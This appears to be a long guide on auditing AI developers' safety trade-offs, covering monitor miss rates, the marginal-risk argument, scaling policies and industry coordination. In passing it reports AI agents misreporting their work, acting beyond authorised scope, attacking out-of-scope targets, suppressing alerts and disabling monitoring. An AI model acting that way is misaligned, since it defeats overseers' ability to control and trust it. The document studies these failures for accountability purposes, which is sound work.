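The invented company could have avoided design B's extra misses by paying for C. It might admit this but argue that B added little danger because a competitor was about to release a model that was just as hard to monitor. This is the marginal-risk argument, the claim that a decision adds little danger because others have created, or will create, the same danger anyway.

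Suppose a less careful rival is three months behind. The argument is that if the company holds B back, its customers will go to the rival, whose monitor misses more of its model's bad actions. The company would also lose revenue, researchers and influence over industry standards, and could no longer study the most capable models to learn how to make them safer. Total danger would rise because the more careful company stepped aside, so accepting a moderate safety cost to stay ahead would be the responsible choice.

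This could be true of a particular decision, but it depends on four claims that an auditor can check separately.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A named rival has the same capability, or will have it by a stated date | The same tests run on the rival's model, or a forecast written before the decision | The rival, evaluators who have tested both models and, after release, the public |
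| Restraint would not change what the rival does | The rival's written policy on competitors, and its reaction to earlier delays | Mostly the rival |
| The decision adds little danger | Estimates of the total danger with and without the decision | The company and its evaluators |
| The company uses its lead to reduce risk | Staff and computing moved to safety after earlier gains, and safety methods that rivals copied | The company, and the rivals that copied it |

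The full argument holds only if all four claims are true. If an auditor thinks each claim is 80% likely, and the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

To support this argument, the company needs evidence of a rival that is equally capable and no safer. Evidence of capability alone can weaken the company's case. If the rival releases a model that scores 85 and its monitor catches 94% of planted bad actions, the rival has shown that a combination the company called impossible can be built.

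The hardest claim to check is whether restraint would change a rival's behaviour, because it concerns something that didn't happen. The record of 2026 is mixed. OpenAI immediately matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its own top models until the end of the year. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models. This sequence doesn't show that OpenAI's restraint caused Anthropic's. By contrast, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) reports that xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a certain test, and a week later released one that lied 71.9%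 of the time. xAI said the rule did not apply to a coding model. An auditor should therefore ask about the particular rival the company has in mind.

How much danger a decision adds depends on the kind of danger. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one model, so if a rival's model already gives that help freely, a second source adds little. But a model that secretly alters files adds damage wherever it runs. If the invented company uses B internally to help build its successor, no rival's model would have done that work, so the actions the monitor misses add to those at other companies. The marginal-risk argument is therefore weak for a loss of monitorability in internal use, though it is stronger for a product whose customers would otherwise buy something worse.

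A company that says it uses its lead well should be able to show how. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. An auditor could test this by comparing the dates on which different companies adopted the practice. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, so the auditor has to weigh that harm against the benefit. Staff transfers are easier to verify. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic has moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and is shifting well over 100 in that direction.

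Even if all four claims are true, they don't make the trade-off necessary. A rival's launch date might be a good reason to reject a three-month delay, but C needed more computing power and no extra time. The company has to say which alternatives competition ruled out.

### Five companies that each add one point

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming year is 3%, and five developers each plan to release a model that would add one percentage point. Each truthfully tells its board that its model would contribute only one point of the total. If all five boards approve, the risk more than doubles, from 3% to 8%.

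The order of release also affects how large each company's contribution to the risk looks. The first company raises the risk from 3% to 4%, an increase of a third, while the fifth raises it from 7% to 8%, an increase of a seventh. Both add one percentage point, but the later company can describe its contribution as smaller.

To find out how much risk a company's decision adds, an auditor has to estimate what the risk would have been if the company had held back. That baseline depends on how its competitors would have responded.

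| If one company holds back, the other four | Baseline | Risk its release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead, and one also fills the gap it leaves | 8% | 0 points |
| Go ahead as planned | 7% | 1 point |
| Go ahead, except for one that also holds back | 6% | 2 points |
| All hold back too | 3% | 5 points |

A company that says it adds one point of risk is right only if the others would have gone ahead regardless. To claim that it adds none, it must show that a rival would have created the same added risk in its place.

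Each of the five companies, deciding alone, can correctly use a baseline of 7%. But if they could have decided together, the relevant baseline is 3%, and their joint decision added five percentage points. An auditor should report both figures. All five releases would have passed a rule that allowed any single decision adding less than two percentage points.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

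Anthropic used to promise more than its competitors did. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*) if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

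The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

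Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable means assuming that Anthropic's restraint would not change what its rivals do, which is the claim that most needs evidence.

If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it has to disclose four things:

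- how its capabilities and safeguards, present and future, compare with its competitors'
- how the comparison affected its risk assessment
- the benefits of keeping its models in use or advancing the frontier
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation, including its contacts with other developers

If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its share is small. This helps prevent the mistake in the five-company example. But none of the four disclosures requires evidence of how rivals would react if Anthropic held back, and the duty to disclose begins only when Anthropic itself decides that the industry-wide risk is high.

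In an appendix on "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, Anthropic commits to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and its own fall short. It makes no commitment to delay in a close race in which at least one company is careless, which is when companies are most likely to use the marginal-risk argument. Anthropic also has to delay only if it has the specified evidence, whereas an auditor would want it to have evidence before going ahead.

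In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, takes significant responsibility for the change. He points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, though he accepts that the company gave people the impression of a binding promise. Gallagher quotes his main complaint about the old rules, that they created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the same perverse incentive. Reaching a threshold could trigger very burdensome safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. This is a serious argument, because a company that admits a danger and continues is at least easier to audit than one that has convinced itself there is no danger.

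Critics reply that Anthropic should have made the promise conditional from the start if that was what it meant. One participant in the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussion on the forum LessWrong called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Gallagher blames a system in which companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance. In her view, the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. Both criticisms are compatible with Karnofsky's account. Under the old policy, an auditor could check whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were ready. Now the auditor also has to check what Anthropic believed about its competitors.

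Anthropic has since revised the wording several times. Anthropic (2026) says in its change log that version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified that the company remained free, as before, to pause whenever it thinks fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), of 8 July, keeps the marginal-risk clauses and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover, which states an intention but does not commit the company to pausing. In an October roadmap, Anthropic planned a further policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

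In November the company delayed training its next model by six weeks, which went further than its policy required. Business Today reports that it may extend the delay in January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was significant given the competition. The decision shows that a leading developer can withstand at least a short delay without an agreement from its rivals. It is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic could withstand a long one.

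### The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in a given area if another developer releases a highly capable system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

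OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's policy in one respect, because OpenAI has to confirm what a rival has done, while Anthropic can also consider what its rivals may build. OpenAI must also announce publicly that it is relying on the clause, which helps an auditor because relying on it without an announcement would break OpenAI's own rule.

But a promise to remain safer than the least careful rival may constrain a company very little. If a rival's monitor misses 25% of bad actions, the invented company could let its miss rate rise from 5% to 24% and still be safer. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but only if OpenAI uses the right baseline. Each of the five companies in the example could have said that one point did not meaningfully add to the total.

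A company can also relax a requirement by interpreting it generously. Gallagher describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged that its protections against misalignment might not appear to meet the framework's standard. But it argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required these protections only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside critics concluded that the wording was clear. An auditor who looked only for announced adjustments would miss a case like this. The clause may have changed when OpenAI overhauled its controls in August 2026.

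### Could the companies have held back together?

Developers in a race face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do, but all would prefer everyone to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. Altman said then that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

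The same week, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. After that, no large developer could plausibly claim that its rivals' senior staff had shown no interest in joint restraint.

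In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed embedded evaluators, then common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that using an extra year or two to improve alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

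Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that competitors Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the Anthropic CEO's proposal to slow down. Musk's support was narrower. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address the risk from a model that is dangerous inside the company. Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

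In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A limit agreed while one company is ahead might help keep it ahead, so a rival that shared the safety concern could still have a commercial reason to refuse.

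Competition law is another obstacle to coordination. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms are "legally challenging" and need government support. Lawfare argues that real and perceived uncertainty about antitrust law discourages companies from working together on safety, and that a coordinated pause is the form of cooperation most likely to raise concerns. But thezvi argues that a company can agree to a restriction in response to a law or lawsuit without an antitrust problem, and that Anthropic could hold back a model without announcing any commitment.

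In late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a safety-focused standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). thezvi reports that they hoped to form it by early 2027. An auditor reviewing a decision made in spring 2026 can't count SAFA as an alternative, because it didn't exist then. Once it exists, a member that cites its rivals' behaviour should have to show that it raised the matter there.

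### Pachocki's proposal for a common limit

A joint limit needs a quantity that companies can measure and compare. On 22 November Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text or code. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, and a lower figure means better prediction.

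For example, a model that gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50% would have a log-perplexity of (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3 = 0.92. Free Press Journal reports the figures OpenAI published for its own models. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training. The third column converts the figures into the typical probability a model gives the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

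| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Range OpenAI expects to enter | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Nobody could have predicted from the scores alone which abilities would appear at each level. Pachocki expects more surprises in the next range and thinks that AI-driven research could bring a large number of rapid advances "as soon as 2027". He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone, given in The Vanguard USA, is developing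 a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

Pachocki listed several weaknesses himself. Companies use different training and test data, and perplexity doesn't correspond directly to the tasks people care about. The lowest possible score is unknown, so progress will seem to slow near it even if the models are still becoming much more capable. Perplexity also misses improvements made after the first stage of training, which could be a serious weakness. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score would probably have allowed most of that progress.

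Microsoft quickly followed OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model. Microsoft could compare it directly with OpenAI's models because it splits text into tokens the same way and had access to OpenAI's test data. For other companies, Suleyman suggested measuring bits per byte, which does not depend on how a model splits text. In his statement, he supported publishing the figures but did not accept a limit. The Vanguard USA found no other developer agreeing to the proposal in either OpenAI's post or the first press report on it.

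thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too. Anthropic may have had a legal reason to wait, since it had just sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. Its filing for the sale also stated that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". An auditor should set that sentence beside Amodei's essays, and set both beside the six-week delay the company announced at the end of November.

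A shared limit on perplexity would reduce the pressure to release first, but it might not prevent a choice like B, because two models can predict text equally well and still differ greatly in how much of their reasoning a monitor can read. To protect monitorability, developers would have to include it among the "other measurements" that Pachocki left open.

### What the company did to make joint restraint possible

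A company that says its rivals left it no choice can fairly be asked what it did about them. The auditor should put these questions to it and ask for documents from before the decision:

- Which rival did it have in mind, and how did it compare that rival's safeguards with its own?
- Did it offer to hold back if others did, on terms that an outsider could verify?
- Did it take legal advice on which kinds of cooperation were lawful, or ask the authorities for guidance?
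- Did it support, oppose or ignore laws that would have bound its rivals as well?
- What did it publish that would have let other companies compare themselves with it?

Lobbying records can be revealing, because a company that opposed a common rule has little ground to complain that none existed. Amodei's November essay is evidence in Anthropic's favour. He calls for legislation that would bind every frontier developer, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Business Today reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period itself. OpenAI can cite its decision to publish figures that help its competitors.

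The rival's identity also determines which kind of coordination was relevant. An American company worried about another American company could have sought a domestic agreement, whatever China did. A company that cites China as its rival should name a Chinese developer and estimate when it would catch up. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is large enough to weaken this objection. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part.

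An auditor can similarly ask the invented company whether it would still have chosen B if every rival had agreed to hold back. If so, competition was not the reason for the decision. If not, the table of who controls each alternative should show what the company did to get such an agreement.

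## Reporting the verdict and making it count

The auditor has to write each finding so that a board can act on it and a critic can check it. Each one needs six parts: the trade-off claim, the verdict, the evidence and its strength, what the auditor could not see, who disagreed, and what result would reverse the verdict.

The auditor should quote the company's claim and give its date. Each piece of evidence should get its own grade, because a single grade for the whole finding would hide differences in strength. For design B, the trial log is strong evidence that someone at the company had tested C before 12 March, but a trial with 100 planted actions is much weaker evidence that C would be safer in use.

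A list of missing documents is useful only if the auditor explains how those documents could change the verdict. The choice of B would look worse if logs of other abandoned designs revealed a cheaper alternative, and better if contracts with computing suppliers showed that C was impossible to run.

Disagreement within the audit team belongs in the finding too, so that readers know a reasonable person could reach another verdict. An auditor who states in advance what result would reverse the verdict shows the company how to overturn it and gives up the freedom to demand more evidence later.

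A finding on design B could fit on one page:

| Part | Finding on design B, 15 September |
|---|---|
| Claim | Board paper, 20 June: no other option gives nearly all of B's five-point gain with fewer missed bad actions |
| Verdict | Avoidable at a stated price: design C, for about $3 million a month more |
| Strong evidence | The log of C's trial predates the decision of 12 March |
| Moderate evidence | C scored 85 and its monitor missed 6 of 100 planted actions, against 30 of 200 for B; the 95% interval for the difference is about 2 to 16 percentage points |
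| Weak evidence | The price assumes that running cost rises in proportion to computing |
| Not seen | Supplier contracts (could show that C was not feasible); logs of two other abandoned designs (could reveal a cheaper option) |
| Disagreement | The head of research thinks C's trial was too small to rely on; one of the three auditors preferred "not shown" |
| What would reverse it | In a trial with 1,000 planted actions, C scores below 84 or its monitor misses as many as B's; or proof that no supplier could have provided the computing in time |

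The company's reply should appear beside the finding, in full, and any recommendation in a separate section.

### Consequences and who can impose them

| Consequence | When it would suit design B | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | A serious search finds nothing better, and a named person accepts the remaining risk | Head of research or chief executive |
| Proceed with conditions and an expiry date | B stays in use while the company prepares to switch to C | Chief executive or board |
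| Pay for the safer alternative | A larger trial confirms C's results | Finance director, or the board over the director's objection |
| Test the missing alternative first | C's trial is too small to justify the expense | Head of research, if the finance director provides the computing |
| Stop | B's misses are intolerable and no interim safeguard works | Chief executive or board; a court, if the law allows it |

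The auditor appears nowhere in the last column, so each recommendation should name the person who can carry it out.

Developers sometimes stop work and set conditions for restarting it. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. It restarted the largest of these on 28 August 2026, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra*. Its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. In both cases, OpenAI set the requirements and decided for itself whether it had met them.

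Outside authorities also have some power. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), drawing on a POLITICO report, mentions a binding 2025 agreement under which an internal OpenAI committee must review each model's safety and security. Thezvi reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until third parties have approved its guardrails. OpenAI responded that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies.

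An auditor who wants legal backing for a finding should check which of the company's documents has legal force. Gallagher reports that Anthropic chose to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is more detailed but voluntary. A company with this arrangement could break its stricter policy without breaking the law. The maximum fine under the California act is $1 million per violation.

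### Why an accepted cost needs an expiry date

The reason for accepting a safety cost can weaken while the safety cost stays the same. The invented company's best defence of B is that C would cost $3 million a month more. If the price of computing halved, B would cost $5 million a month and C $6.5 million, so B would save only $1.5 million. The monitor would still miss 90 more bad actions per 1,000 with B than with C. If the company then doubled its use of B, the saving would return to $3 million, but the number of missed actions would double.

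Other reasons expire sooner. A launch date stops being a reason once the launch has happened, and a rival's expected model may never appear. Meanwhile, switching from B back to A gets harder as customers build products on B and the engineers who understood A move to other projects.

A review date is weak protection, because B stays in use if nobody holds the review. With an expiry date, the company loses its permission to use B unless a named person renews it, so whoever wants to keep B has to make the case again. The decision should also name what would replace B.

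Conditions need the same precision. The company's minutes say it will reopen the decision if misses exceed 20% in later tests, but they don't schedule a test or say how large it should be. If the true miss rate rose to 22%, a test with 200 planted actions would still show 20% or less more than a quarter of the time. With 1,000 actions, this would happen only about 7% of the time. A better condition might read:

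- The head of monitoring tests B every month with 1,000 new planted actions.
- If the monitor misses more than 200, the company limits B to tasks whose results a person checks, until the board decides otherwise.
- Permission to use B ends on 31 March unless the board renews it after seeing the results of a larger trial of C.

A board can start renewing the permission out of habit. If it has renewed twice for the same reason and nobody has run the trial of C, the expiry date is no longer prompting a real review.

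### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

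Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another respect, becoming less prone to "model laziness", or giving up before finishing a task. Jain said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes a more general version of the claim: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." But OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression and train the same base model further, which suggests it didn't consider this particular loss unavoidable.

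Jain explained the decision, but the press accounts attribute it to the company, so outsiders can't tell whether Jain, a committee or Altman had the final say. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal did not identify the two evaluations on which the model did worse. Without their names, scores and pass marks, outsiders also can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra narrowly missed the standard or failed it badly.

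Tests of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, show why the choice of evaluation matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often than Sol did. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model might have behaved differently because it knew it was in a simulation. The tasks differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's 0% would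 have expected much better behaviour in the institute's test.

OpenAI deserves credit for withholding a finished model shortly before its launch. It is less clear how much the decision reveals about the company's priorities. Altman described it on CNBC as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a safety problem. It would be harder to withhold a model that customers love but monitors can't read.

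OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but withheld it, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the new model's skill at professional work but doesn't say whether OpenAI had fixed the two regressions. An auditor should ask for both models' results on the evaluations that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, and ask whether staff kept using that model internally.

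### xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1

xAI set its standard in public. MASK is a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the company's August 2025 framework, which made a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK a condition for deployment. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, the company reported a rate of 71.9%.

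Gallagher writes that xAI considered the threshold inapplicable to a coding model, but xAI doesn't mention the threshold in the card. It wrote there that the result did not "pose serious concerns" because the model was meant for coding and the company didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. But xAI also acknowledged that people could use it as a general chat model, so it ran most of the usual evaluations. Gallagher quotes no reply from xAI to the criticism.

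xAI ran MASK without the software that lets the model work as a coding agent, so the score may not predict how honest the model is about code. This is a point in xAI's favour, but a test in the coding setting would have been needed to show that the model was more honest there. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts as an agent.

xAI also suggested that the high rate might be partly due to its safety training, which teaches the model to answer anything that isn't clearly a prohibited request. That is close to a trade-off claim, with honesty lost in return for fewer needless refusals. xAI could have tested it by training a version without that part of the safety training and running MASK again.

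The framework that xAI (2025) published in December keeps the limit and has no exception for coding models. But it allows that the expected benefits of a particular type of release may outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark, as with a model that could help hackers but is released only to trusted defenders. An auditor would have to check whether the August version had the same clause, and whether anyone at xAI invoked it before the release.

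The limit may have been a poor choice. The LessWrong post argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A company that comes to agree can replace the test, but it should publish its reasons and make the change before it knows the next model's score.

An outsider can verify far more about xAI's decision than about OpenAI's, because xAI published both the limit and the score that exceeded it. OpenAI showed more restraint but gave the public almost nothing to check. An auditor should therefore judge a company's openness and its caution separately.

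### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about their safety. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

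Bonta also refers to 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these are cases OpenAI itself reported to his office, in which it lost control of agents during testing, not confirmed cyberattacks. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

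OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though the court could count violations in other ways. The ordered changes and the lost profits would probably matter much more than the penalties.

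The case matters to a trade-off auditor mainly for the evidence it could produce. An invited assessor sees what OpenAI has agreed to show, whereas each side in a California civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before the trial. The state could ask for the budget requests, internal messages and test plans that would show whether anyone had proposed monitoring the hacking test and who refused. It could also question former employees, and a confidentiality agreement would not normally excuse them from answering. If OpenAI objected that a document contained trade secrets, a judge could still order the company to hand it over on terms that keep it from the public. The state would not normally be able to obtain OpenAI's conversations with its lawyers.

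The public nuisance claim might require the court to consider nearly the same question as the auditor. California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could defend the tests as necessary for measuring dangerous abilities, and the state could reply that safer tests would have measured the same thing. But a judge has to decide whether OpenAI broke the law, which may not require comparing the tests with safer ones. The case could also take years, or settle with the documents still sealed.

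Lawsuits may also make companies less willing to commission audits. A verdict of "avoidable" would help a plaintiff, so a company may have its lawyers commission the audit and then claim that the result is confidential. This is another reason to settle publication rights before the audit starts.

### How an audit fails after the fieldwork

An accurate finding can easily be ignored if no one has to respond to it. A report with no named recipient or reply deadline is a sign of this problem. ITPro's account of OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors mentions no duty to act on what they find. An auditor can ask for a clause requiring a named executive to accept or reject each recommendation in writing, with reasons, within, say, 30 days. The clause wouldn't force the company to adopt any recommendation, but it would give the next auditor a record of the company's responses.

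An audit programme can also fail because every verdict is favourable. xAI concluded that Grok Code Fast 1 presented a "low risk" overall, and used the same words in *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) a few weeks later. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives that model's dishonesty rate on MASK as 47% with reasoning switched on and 63% without, so one of its two modes was above xAI's limit. Readers learn nothing from a conclusion that stays the same regardless of the scores. An outside reviewer's verdicts can have the same problem. If one trade-off in five were avoidable, a reviewer who examined 20 at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding no avoidable ones. Readers who see 20 favourable verdicts in a row should therefore ask how the reviewer chose the cases and whether any reports went unpublished.

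A shifting threshold is harder to spot, because the company may change the test but keep the same numerical limit. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a test called "MASK-Rectified". If this is a revised version of MASK, its results can't be compared with the old limit until xAI has scored an earlier model on both versions. Scores just below a limit are also worth checking. Gallagher reports a score of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which could be a real improvement or the result of training to the test. She contrasts this with financial accounting, where an independent board under a federal regulator writes the standards and companies can't adjust them to suit their results.

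Finally, the report may come after the release, when stopping means withdrawing a product. The auditor can check for this by comparing the report's date with the date customers first had access. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety testing and hadn't answered questions about whether a system card existed. Even a report published on time may contain figures that the company later corrects. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, and five days later the company corrected its results on MASK and three other tests. Publishing the correction was good practice, but an auditor would still want to know which figures the people who approved the release had seen.

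A developer can also rely on an old report when a new one is missing. In February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When Gallagher's organisation asked for new risk evaluations, Google said that the existing ones applied because the mode ran on the older model. It later said that it had done more tests, which confirmed the update was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. An auditor can prevent this confusion by stating in the finding exactly which model version it covers.

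## A full audit from the public record: the architecture of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. That week the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model partly with recurrent depth, which passes data through some of the model's layers more than once before it writes anything. OpenAI disclosed at launch that Astra was substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models. An auditor would want to know how much of the added difficulty came from recurrent depth, and whether OpenAI could have gained the same benefit more safely.

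An outsider who audits this decision has no agreement with OpenAI and can't see its files, so the evidence is limited to the system card, statements by OpenAI's staff, press reports and a study of causes that OpenAI published in November. These sources contain a good deal of information about the loss, some about its causes, and very little about the designs OpenAI rejected.

OpenAI's main public arguments are that Astra's computation is not much deeper than that of older models, that something other than the architecture caused one of the measured changes, and that the model is better behaved overall. None of these is a trade-off claim, so the auditor has to draft one and ask OpenAI to correct it. It might read: "When OpenAI chose Astra's architecture, no other design, budget or schedule would have given nearly all the benefit of recurrent depth with a smaller loss of monitorability."

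### What OpenAI has confirmed

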